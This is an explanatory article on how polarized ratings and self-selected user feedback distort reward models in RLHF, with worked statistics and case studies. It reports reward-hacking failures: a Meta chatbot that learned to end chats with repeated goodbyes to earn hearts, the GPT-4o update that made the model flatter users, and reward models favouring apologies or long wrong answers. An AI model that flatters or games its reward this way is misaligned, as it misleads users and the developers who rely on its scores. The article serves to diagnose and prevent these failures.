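Ratings of the same responses by different raters are better evidence of scale effects. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected about 4,000 human ratings of responses by Alpaca-7B, a small early model, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 80% of the ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so positive imbalance was at least about 80%. People gave many responses a 7, but the exact share appears only in a chart, so polarity can't be computed from the published numbers.

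Bansal and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate the same responses. It gave a similar share of ratings above 4, but most of its ratings were 5s or 6s and fewer than 5% were 7s. Both the people and the model generally rated the responses as good, so the difference in 7s probably comes mainly from where each set the threshold for a perfect score.

Some developers train reward models on scores from AI raters. GPT-3.5's restrained scoring isn't typical of newer raters. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested several AI raters on pairs of responses where the preferred one was already known. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. The suggested explanation is that most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

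AI raters also differ from each other. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same candidate solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. The scores from two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, while those from two GPT-OSS models were spread across the scale. For the GPT-OSS models, changing the wording of the instructions shifted the scores but hardly changed which solutions ranked higher. So a distorted histogram doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is wrong, but when nearly every score is a 10, most solutions are tied and can't be ranked against each other.

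The company that supplies the raters may also affect how scores are distributed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected graded comparisons on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Scores in the general, science and coding parts of the dataset have two peaks, near −2 and 2, while those in the multilingual part have one peak near 0, as in HelpSteer2-Preference.

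Two peaks are less surprising in graded comparisons than in ratings. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so if raters usually find one response clearly better, there will be a peak on each side. The peaks are also not at the ends of the scale. But the difference between the parts still needs an explanation. Scale AI supplied the raters for the three parts with two peaks, and another company, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual part.

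Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so the responses differed less. The coding prompts came from the same collection and still produced two peaks, which somewhat favors the first explanation. Because the two companies didn't judge the same pairs, the data can't settle the question.

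Solicited ratings can also cluster at the extremes, and the clearest example comes from a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good research questions. Annotators scored questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding. More than 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s, so they were more polarized than the Amazon reviews of the music CD. The annotators were working through a set of questions, so self-selection is an unlikely cause.

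The scores may be polarized because these criteria are close to yes-or-no judgments. If a question either rests on evidence or doesn't, annotators have little use for a 3, and the scale has more categories than they can use. It's also possible that the questions really were either very good or very bad, in which case the scale works as intended.

### Crowding at the top as models improve

Responses from better models score closer to the top of the scale, especially on basic criteria. The share of coherence scores at the maximum rose from less than half in HelpSteer to about 70% in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that writing coherently is no longer a challenge for the stronger models.

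The threshold model from earlier shows why this is a problem. Suppose latent values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a response gets the highest score if its latent value is above 0.5. Then 31% of responses get the highest score. If a new AI model raises every latent value by 1, that share increases to 69%. Responses with latent values of 0.6 and 2.5 get the same score even though they differ a lot, so a reward model can't learn from their scores which one is better.

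Crowding also makes the remaining differences less reliable. According to *Poolwise*, the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater, measured against the other raters, is 0.62 for helpfulness but only 0.26 for coherence. This doesn't have to mean that raters were careless about coherence. Reliability is roughly

$$\frac{\text{variance of true differences}}{\text{variance of true differences}+\text{variance of rating errors}}$$

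If the errors have a variance of 0.6 and the true differences have a variance of 1, reliability is about 0.63. If the responses become more alike and the variance of the true differences falls to 0.2, reliability drops to 0.25, even though the errors are no larger.

The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, as coherence stopped separating good responses from bad ones. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. When nearly every response is well written, people seem to judge how helpful a response is by whether it is correct.

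Scores on broader criteria have moved toward the top of the scale more slowly. Mean helpfulness rose only from 2.79 to 2.87, even though the models had improved a lot. The prompts had also changed, so the two means aren't strictly comparable. But people may also expect more once they are used to better models. In PRISM-X, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, and participants still gave the newer models only about 60 points. This is weak evidence for rising expectations, because participants rated whole conversations instead of single responses, and most of the models were fairly small.

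These datasets are old by the standards of the field. The Bansal ratings, HelpSteer and PRISM date from 2023, and HelpSteer2 from 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so if a developer asked raters about coherence today, almost every response would probably get the highest score. The published distributions are more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as predictions for new data.

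### Finding the cause in a dataset

Somebody who finds ratings piled up at the ends of the scale can run a few checks to find out why. The first is to plot the scores for each rater and each response as well as for the whole dataset. Suppose ten raters each score the same 100 responses, and half of the 1,000 ratings are 1s and half are 5s. At least three different patterns could produce this histogram:

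- Half of the responses get only 1s and the other half only 5s. The raters agree, so either the responses really differ this much or everyone uses the scale as a yes-or-no question.
- Five raters give only 1s and the other five only 5s. This points to personal offsets, and the ratings contain no information about which responses are better.
- Every response gets five 1s and five 5s, and every rater gives 50 of each. This points to divided opinions or to careless rating.

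Real data will be a mixture, and splitting the variance into a share for raters, a share for responses and a remainder can give an estimate of the size of each part. The split is easiest to interpret if raters get their responses at random. If one rater gets mostly hard prompts, that rater's low scores may look like severity. The plots can also show problems with the interface, such as the spike at 50 in PRISM.

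The next check is to compare frequent raters with occasional ones on the same responses. If people choose what to rate and the occasional raters are more polarized, self-selection is a likely cause, as it was on Yelp. But practice can also make people less extreme, so it helps to compare each frequent rater's early and later ratings. If a rater was just as moderate at the beginning, practice isn't the explanation. When raters have to score everything they get, a difference between the two groups must come from practice, fatigue or personal habits.

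A more direct test for self-selection is to draw a random sample of responses and have assigned raters score all of them. Let $h_k$ be the share of volunteered ratings in category $k$, $g_k$ the share among the assigned raters, and $\bar p$ the overall share of people who volunteer a rating. The feedback probability in category $k$ is then

$$p_k=\bar p\,\frac{h_k}{g_k}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 people who saw a response, 18% of the volunteered ratings were 1s, but 6% of all 1,000 people would have given a 1. The ratio is 3, so with $\bar p$ at 10%, someone who would give a 1 has a 30% probability of leaving feedback. For a 3, the shares are 12% and 24%, so the probability is 5%. If the ratio is about the same for every score, self-selection doesn't explain why the ratings are extreme.

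This test doesn't need a large sample. With 400 independent assigned ratings, a share of 6% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Finding suitable raters is harder. Paid raters may want different things from a response than the users who wrote the prompts, and that difference would appear as self-selection in the formula's result. Asking a random sample of users avoids this problem, as long as most of them answer.

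Raters should score some responses twice, with a delay in between, and different people should score the same responses. If raters often contradict their own earlier scores, many of the extreme ratings are noise. If they repeat their own scores but disagree with each other, either they use the scale differently or their tastes really differ. Comparing how they rank the responses can distinguish the two, because people with different tastes will rank them differently, while a severe rater and a generous one can rank them the same way.

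Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rating with the rounded average of three other people's ratings and found a mean difference of 1.08 points on a seven-point scale. This limits how much a single rating can show, but without repeat ratings by the same person, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from carelessness.

If raters agree with each other and with themselves but nearly all their scores are still at the ends, these checks can't show whether the responses fall into two groups or the middle categories are too narrow. The *IntelliAsk* pilot may have been such a case. More ratings on the same scale wouldn't settle the question. The developer would need to assign some raters at random to a different scale, or have them compare responses within the top group. If they consistently prefer some of the responses that all got a 5, the original scale failed to record real differences.

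## How distorted scores produce a wrong reward, and how to detect it

Distorted scores produce a wrong reward when they change the differences in score between responses. If every rater scored one point too high, training would give the same result, because only differences between rewards matter. Other distortions rank a worse response above a better one, or rank the two correctly but exaggerate the difference. These cause reward misspecification, a gap between what the reward model scores highly and what people value.

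### When strong opinions bring more feedback

Suppose a share $g_k$ of the users who see a response would rate it $k$, and each of them has a feedback probability of $p_k$. The developer sees only the ratings that arrive, and their mean is

$$\bar s_{\text{obs}}=\frac{\sum_k k\,g_k\,p_k}{\sum_k g_k\,p_k}$$

This is a weighted mean, with the feedback probabilities as weights. If the probability is the same for every rating, it cancels and leaves the true mean. Otherwise, the observed mean gives too much weight to the ratings of people who are more likely to give feedback. A reward model that fits the observed mean by regression has the same bias.

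The table shows two hypothetical responses to the same prompt, each seen by 10,000 users. Most users think response A is good, but few love it. Response B divides them.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback probability | 4% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 10% | | |
| A: what users would give | 0 | 500 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 3.65 |
| A: ratings received | 0 | 10 | 30 | 120 | 50 | 210 | 4.00 |
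| B: what users would give | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,500 | 10,000 | 3.40 |
| B: ratings received | 80 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 350 | 505 | 4.11 |

If every user rated, A's average would be 0.25 higher than B's, but in the ratings received, B's average is 0.11 higher. The people who would give B a 5 make up 35% of its users but 69% of its raters. Most of A's users would give it a 4, and 98% of them don't rate it.

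The size of the error follows from the formula. The observed mean exceeds the true mean by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,p)}{\bar p}$$

where the top line is the covariance between a user's rating and that user's feedback probability, and the bottom line is the average feedback probability. The excess is 0.35 for A and 0.71 for B. Survey statisticians call missing data of this kind non-ignorable. As Statistics Canada's *Estimating response probabilities* explains, the quantity that the survey measures is then itself a cause of who answers.

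Collecting more of the same data makes the wrong answer more certain. With 10,000 users per response, A would still come out ahead by chance about one time in ten, but with a million, B would almost always win. Dividing each rating by its feedback probability would restore the true means, but developers rarely know these probabilities.

The order reverses here because delighted users are more willing to give feedback than disappointed ones. If the probabilities for 1s and 5s are swapped, A's observed mean is 3.83 and B's is 2.76, which puts them in the right order but makes the gap more than four times its true size. In Karaman's hotel study, the least satisfied guests were the most likely to post, so a developer can't assume either pattern.

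Selection also affects how much each response counts in training. B gets more than twice as many ratings as A, so it has more than twice the weight in the average loss. If a reward model can't fit every response well, it will fit the divisive ones best. If those responses are often blunt or jokey, the model may also learn to reward bluntness and jokes on prompts that have no ratings.

### Harmless and harmful scale effects

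Even when everyone gives feedback, the rating scale can distort their opinions. Many such distortions preserve order, so a better response never scores lower than a worse one, although the two may tie. If the raters agree and the distortion is the same for all of them, the best response to a prompt still gets the highest score or ties for it.

For some uses, a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. In best-of-N sampling, the AI model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it gives the highest reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for picking good responses only needs to preserve the order of the true rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is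 always optimal for best-of-N sampling, whatever the size of the gaps between its rewards.

Averaging over people removes this protection. Suppose the label for a 4 sounds so demanding that everyone who would have given a 4 gives a 3 instead. This doesn't reverse anybody's ranking of any two responses. But A's mean falls from 3.65 to 3.05, while B's falls only from 3.40 to 3.20, because A had many more 4s. B now has the higher mean, even though every user gave feedback.

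The original means can be disputed too, because they treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Someone who thinks delighting a user is worth much more than satisfying one could reasonably prefer B. Summarizing the ratings differently, or asking people to compare A and B directly, could also give a different answer.

Averaging over prompts causes the same problem even when raters agree perfectly. Suppose a brief style earns a 5 on factual questions and a 2 on requests for advice, while a fuller style earns a 4 on both. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the fuller style has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. If raters record every 4 as a 3, the brief style has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. The same numbers apply to a single prompt if one version of a model always writes a response worth a 4 and another writes a 5 half the time and a 2 otherwise.

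### How reward gaps steer training

The size of the reward gaps matters even for a single prompt, as in the earlier example of the two responses about the president. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the formula behind that example. For a fixed prompt, the developer chooses the probabilities $\pi(y)$ to maximize the average reward minus the penalty, and these probabilities must add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

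$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

where $\lambda$ enforces the constraint and is the same for every response. Subtracting this equation for one response from the equation for another removes $\lambda$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

A linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the KL penalty is weak, the ideal solution puts nearly all of its probability on one kind of response.

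The next table applies the formula to responses A and B, using their mean ratings as rewards. The old model is equally likely to write either response, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Ratings behind the reward | Reward of A minus reward of B | Odds in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | +0.25 | 12 to 1 for A |
| Volunteered, delighted users keenest | −0.11 | 3 to 1 for B |
| Volunteered, disappointed users keenest | +1.07 | 46,000 to 1 for A |
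| Everyone's, with 4s recorded as 3s | −0.15 | 4.5 to 1 for B |

When disappointed users are the most eager to rate, the reward model correctly ranks A above B, but the trained model almost never writes B, even though 35% of users would have given it the top score. A test that checked only whether the reward model prefers A would not detect this problem.

An even stretch is easier to correct because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer who adjusts $\beta$ based on the results can undo the stretch. No choice of $\beta$ can undo a distortion that widens some gaps and narrows others. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a misspecified reward into a true part and a spurious part, and notes that training can shift the AI model toward responses that score high only on the spurious part. Selection creates a spurious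 part of 0.35 for A and 0.71 for B.

Comparisons can exaggerate gaps too, especially between very good responses. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would hardly notice the difference, but under the Bradley-Terry model the rewards differ by 2.3. With $\beta$ at 1, training multiplies the odds in favor of the second response by ten. The reward model probably can't distinguish 99% from 99.9% reliably in the first place. The proposed fix replaces the reward with

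$$\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr)$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of a response that counts as good enough for that prompt. This flattens the reward above the reference level, and the tenfold shift shrinks to about 1%.

Errors near the top do the most damage because training moves the AI model there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much. They assume that the true rewards of the old model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward model reshuffles them through a function $f$ without changing the overall spread. The average true reward after training is then

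$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of a response to which the reward model gives $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight on that response, which grows exponentially with $u$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the top tenth of responses, as the reward model ranks them, gets 63% of the weight, and the bottom half gets less than 1%. A reward model that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly therefore does almost as well as a perfect one once training has moved the AI model moderately far. If it gets the top responses wrong, the results can look fine at first and then collapse.

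This is a problem for scales with crowded top categories, because the reward model's accuracy matters most among the responses that all get a 5. The calculation is simplified, since it treats errors as depending only on quality, whereas real reward models also make errors about length, tone and format. An experiment in the same paper, which used written grading criteria as the reward, is consistent with this result. On health prompts, a model trained with criteria refined by contrasting two great responses beat a fixed opponent 26.5% of the time, compared with 22.4% when the two responses were only good. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the contests.

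Gaps between rewards can also be too small. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model barely separates the responses that the AI model is likely to write, training is slow even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of these rewards.

Researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human judgment. They made a copy of that reward model that kept its ranking of responses but shrank the gaps between scores. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. Even so, training with less accurate models that had wider gaps raised the original reward model's scores faster than training with the perfectly ranked copy. The advantage may not last, because with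 longer training a less accurate reward model reaches its limit sooner and can start to do harm. After one pass through the training prompts, the average of reward variance and accuracy predicted improvement better (a correlation of 0.94) than variance alone (0.83).

Razin and colleagues first put all the rewards on a common scale, so the overall size of the numbers doesn't explain the result. The likely parallel in rating data is a reward model trained on scores that are nearly all 5s, since those scores provide little training signal for separating the responses that a good AI model usually writes.

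### Personal offsets that look like quality

The examples so far left out differences between raters. If one rater adds half a point to every score and another subtracts half a point, a worse response can look better. For example, the generous rater might score a response whose true score is 3.4, while the severe rater scores another response to the same prompt whose true score is 3.8. The dataset then contains a 3.9 and a 3.3, so the worse response looks better by 0.6.

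In general, the observed difference between two responses is

$$(v_1-v_2)+(\bar b_1-\bar b_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the latent values and $\bar b_1$ and $\bar b_2$ are the average offsets of the people who rated each response. If the same people rate both, the second bracket is zero. If different people rate them, and the developer assigns $m$ raters to each at random, the bracket has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b\sqrt{2/m}$, where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the offsets. The personal averages in PRISM-X had a standard deviation of about 12 points out of 100. If that were all due to offsets, the error in a difference would typically be about 17 points with one rater per response and 10 points with three.

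When raters are assigned to responses at random, their errors partly cancel in a large dataset, because a style scored by a severe rater on one prompt will be scored by a generous one on another. Systematic assignment is worse. If severe raters mostly score one AI model's responses, the reward model learns to give that model's style low rewards, and more data from the same raters doesn't correct this.

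An offset that affects all responses to a prompt equally is less harmful. If severe raters score all the coding prompts, every response to such a prompt loses the same amount, which cancels in training. But the reward model may learn to associate the low scores with code rather than with the raters' severity, and then penalize code on prompts where only some responses include it.

A constant offset also drops out when one person compares two responses. Sun and colleagues model a rater's private view of a response as its true reward plus a bias that can depend on the prompt, the response and the rater. Only the difference between the two biases can change the choice, and the Bradley-Terry model follows if these differences are random draws from a logistic distribution. A bias that most raters share, such as a liking for long responses, isn't random in this way and ends up in the learned reward.

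### What benchmarks miss

Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks, which are public sets of prompts with responses of known quality. A typical benchmark counts how often the reward model gives the highest reward to the best response. This count stays the same if the gaps between rewards are ten times too large, or if all rewards for one prompt are too high by the same amount. Benchmark questions also tend to have clear right answers, so they barely test how the model rewards responses that people disagree about.

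*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in use. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling.

Training results were harder to predict from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues trained an AI model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different base model from the AI model being trained, or had learned from different prompts.

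This contrast would make sense if best-of-N sampling needs only the right order of scores, while training also needs the right gaps between them. But the experiment didn't vary the gaps separately, so it can't confirm that explanation. One part of *RewardBench 2* tests gaps directly, using 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

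Other studies also find that high benchmark scores are a poor guide to training results:

- Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation with the results of RLHF.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a better RewardBench score doesn't necessarily lead to a better chat model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise rewards by making responses longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.
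- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the rankings from three benchmarks with results after PPO, and the rank correlations were only 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between responses. Their scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. Training an AI model with one of them, Qwen3-14B, steadily improved it. Training with the other, RRM-32B, made the model much worse, although the reward kept rising.

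Lai and colleagues think RRM-32B often chose correctly for bad reasons. In their example, a reward model prefers a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. An AI model in training can then learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, supplied the reference reasons and judged whether the reasons matched.

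These studies show that a reward model can pass a ranking test and still train an AI model badly, but none of them traces the failures to selection or scale effects in human ratings. A low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is weak evidence for choosing it over another good reward model.

### Testing a finished reward model

A developer needs new human judgments to find out whether distorted scores have damaged a reward model. Testing on held-back original data isn't enough, because that data has the same selection bias as the training data. A reward model that gives A a 4.00 and B a 4.11 will match held-back volunteered ratings perfectly.

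The first thing to measure is the reward model's accuracy on an unselected sample. The developer draws prompts at random from real use, has the AI model write new responses, and gets judgments from a random sample of users or from assigned raters. It matters that the responses come from the AI model the developer is about to train. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on other models' responses ranked 76% of pairs from those models correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the AI model being trained.

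Even a good reward model will not get close to 100% accuracy, because people disagree. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum on held-out data at 60–75%. With 400 independent pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. A test of that size is enough to find a serious fault, but not to choose between two similar reward models.

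Accuracy doesn't measure whether the gaps between rewards are the right size, so the developer should also check calibration by score band. For a reward model trained on comparisons, this means grouping pairs of responses by their difference in reward and measuring how often people prefer the higher-reward response. They should prefer it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. If they prefer it only 73% of the time at a difference of 2, the gaps there are about twice as large as they should be.

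The developer of a reward model trained on ratings can group responses into bands by predicted rating and compare each band's average prediction with its average rating from unselected raters. If the predictions are too high by the same amount in every band, this won't harm training. If the excess grows toward the top, the predicted gaps between bands are too large. Errors in different directions can also cancel out within a band. For example, A and B would both fall in a band around 4, and the band's average would not show that the reward model has them in the wrong order. The developer could detect this by splitting each band into responses that people agree on and responses that divide them.

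Developers should report accuracy on pairs of good responses separately, because easy pairs can hide a failure there. Suppose a test has 800 pairs of a good and a bad response, and 200 pairs in which both are good. A reward model that gets 90% of the first group right and guesses on the second has an overall accuracy of 82%, which looks fine, but it can't tell which is better among the responses that training will favor. Developers should use people's ratings to decide which responses are good, since choosing them by reward would build the reward model's errors into the test.

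The last test is to have people judge the responses the reward model scores highest, because selecting for high reward also selects for errors that raise the reward. Suppose the reward is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top response out of 16 will have a reward about 2.5 above the mean, but only half of that will come from true quality.

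The responses that a reward model scores highest can be much worse than their scores indicate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows a wrong answer to a math problem that got a higher reward than 99.8% of the responses scored, apparently because it was long and full of reasoning steps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The AI model being trained with it learned to apologize and kept doing so until the training collapsed. The reward rises during such a failure, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Lambert and Calandra criticize the common practice of treating a rising reward as proof that the AI model is getting better.

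To run this test, the developer has the AI model write batches of, say, 4, 16 and 256 responses to each prompt. People then compare the response the reward model scores highest in each batch with a random one from the same batch, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the top-scoring response more often at 16 than at 4, but less often at 256 than at 16, the reward model is useful for mild selection and misleading for strong selection. In that case the developer should use a larger $\beta$ or stop training earlier, and repeat the comparison on the trained model's own responses.

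## Correcting for who chooses to give feedback

The hearts and thumbs that people leave under a chatbot's responses are the closest match to online reviews, because users choose whether to leave them, and most never do. Developers still want to train on this feedback because it comes from real users and costs almost nothing to collect. Meta and OpenAI have both done so and published accounts of what went wrong.

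### Meta's Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and then trained a chatbot to earn more of them.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. If a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return.

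The training data consisted of a million conversations, each labeled 1 if the last response got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Because hearts are so rare, Han and colleagues raised their share to 10% of the data. This makes it easier to learn from rare cases, but it doesn't correct for who gives hearts, since a response that a user loved but didn't give a heart is still labeled 0. The change multiplies the odds of a heart by about 110 for every response, so the ranking of responses stays the same.

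The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Han and colleagues then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three were also trained with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), learned from annotators' comparisons. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

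| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, while the second is clearly real. The helpfulness score comes from the helpfulness reward model, so the aggressive version's 16% drop in that score does not directly measure what users thought.

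The new versions were more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues trace this to the training data. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message.

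The chance of a heart is the share of users who love a response times the probability that those users give feedback. A goodbye can raise the feedback probability without making anyone like the response more. Neither a reward model trained on hearts nor the live test, which also counts hearts, can distinguish this from a better response. A 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Users may have been happier, or the chatbot may have created more of the moments when people give hearts. The lower helpfulness score suggests that better responses don't explain the whole increase.

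The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such cases, with little success, and relied on the safety reward instead. For the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

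### Thumbs and continued conversations

Another Meta team decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The team also trained models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

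In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and of continuing largely agreed with the annotators' preferences about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases:

- Delayed feedback: users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The reward model then prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Ending bias: users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
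- Uneven ratios: the ratio of positive to negative feedback differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict feedback by recognizing the use, without judging the response.
- Confounding context: the reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

Delayed feedback and ending bias raise the reward of the wrong kinds of response. The other two can also do harm, even though anything that raises the reward of every response to a prompt equally cancels out in training. A reward model that mostly recognizes the context may learn little about the response, and then the differences in reward between responses are too small or mostly noise.

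Nie and colleagues therefore used thumbs-up and continuation only as extra scores in rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the AI model on the responses selected by best-of-N sampling. This optimizes the scores less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because it only selects among a few responses that the model already writes.

The team's other reason was the failure of version 12. They tracked how often a reward model scored a new version's responses higher than the old version's. This win rate was usually 50–65% for successful versions. For version 12, it was 70.7% on user conversations but 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, the number of days on which people used the product hardly changed (+0.05%), but active users used it 2.9% less. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions.

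After that, the team aimed for a win rate of about 60%, with an upper limit of 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again. The limit is a rule of thumb based on one product and one clear failure, so other developers have little reason to copy the number. The reward model that gave the 70.7% had learned from annotators' preferences, so the version 12 failure shows how far a chatbot can overfit even a cleaner signal, not that thumbs were to blame.

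### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The model began to flatter users, support their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked good when tested alone. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. It published no experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed.

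Before the update's release, automated evaluations looked good but didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. In such user tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs feedback, among other things. If the reward and the test both rely on thumbs, they can share an error, as with Meta's hearts.

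In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Relying on short-term feedback is a different problem from hearing only from the users who choose to rate. If people who like flattery are more eager to give a thumbs-up, ratings from the silent users would help. But if most users enjoy being agreed with in the moment and regret it later, the model would still learn to flatter even if every user rated its responses. The remedies below deal only with missing ratings.

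### Asking a random sample of users

The most reliable remedy is to ask users chosen at random. A developer could randomly select one in every 1,000 of the AI model's responses and ask the user to rate it. The selection has to happen before the user reacts. It must also include responses in the middle of a conversation, or the ending bias returns.

This doesn't take many ratings. In the running example, the true averages are 3.65 for response A and 3.40 for response B, but B has the higher average among the volunteered ratings. If the developer asks 100 random users to rate each response and all of them answer, A comes out ahead about 93% of the time. With 400 users per response, it almost always does.

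Some of the people asked won't answer, and those with strong opinions will probably answer more often, as very satisfied guests did in Karaman's hotel study. Asking can still help a lot. Suppose the chance of answering is 60% for users who would give a 1, 50% for a 2, 40% for a 3, 50% for a 4 and 70% for a 5. The averages are then 3.72 for A and 3.52 for B, so the order is right and the gap is close to the true one. Someone who would give a 5 is less than twice as likely as someone who would give a 3 to answer when asked, but ten times as likely to volunteer a rating.

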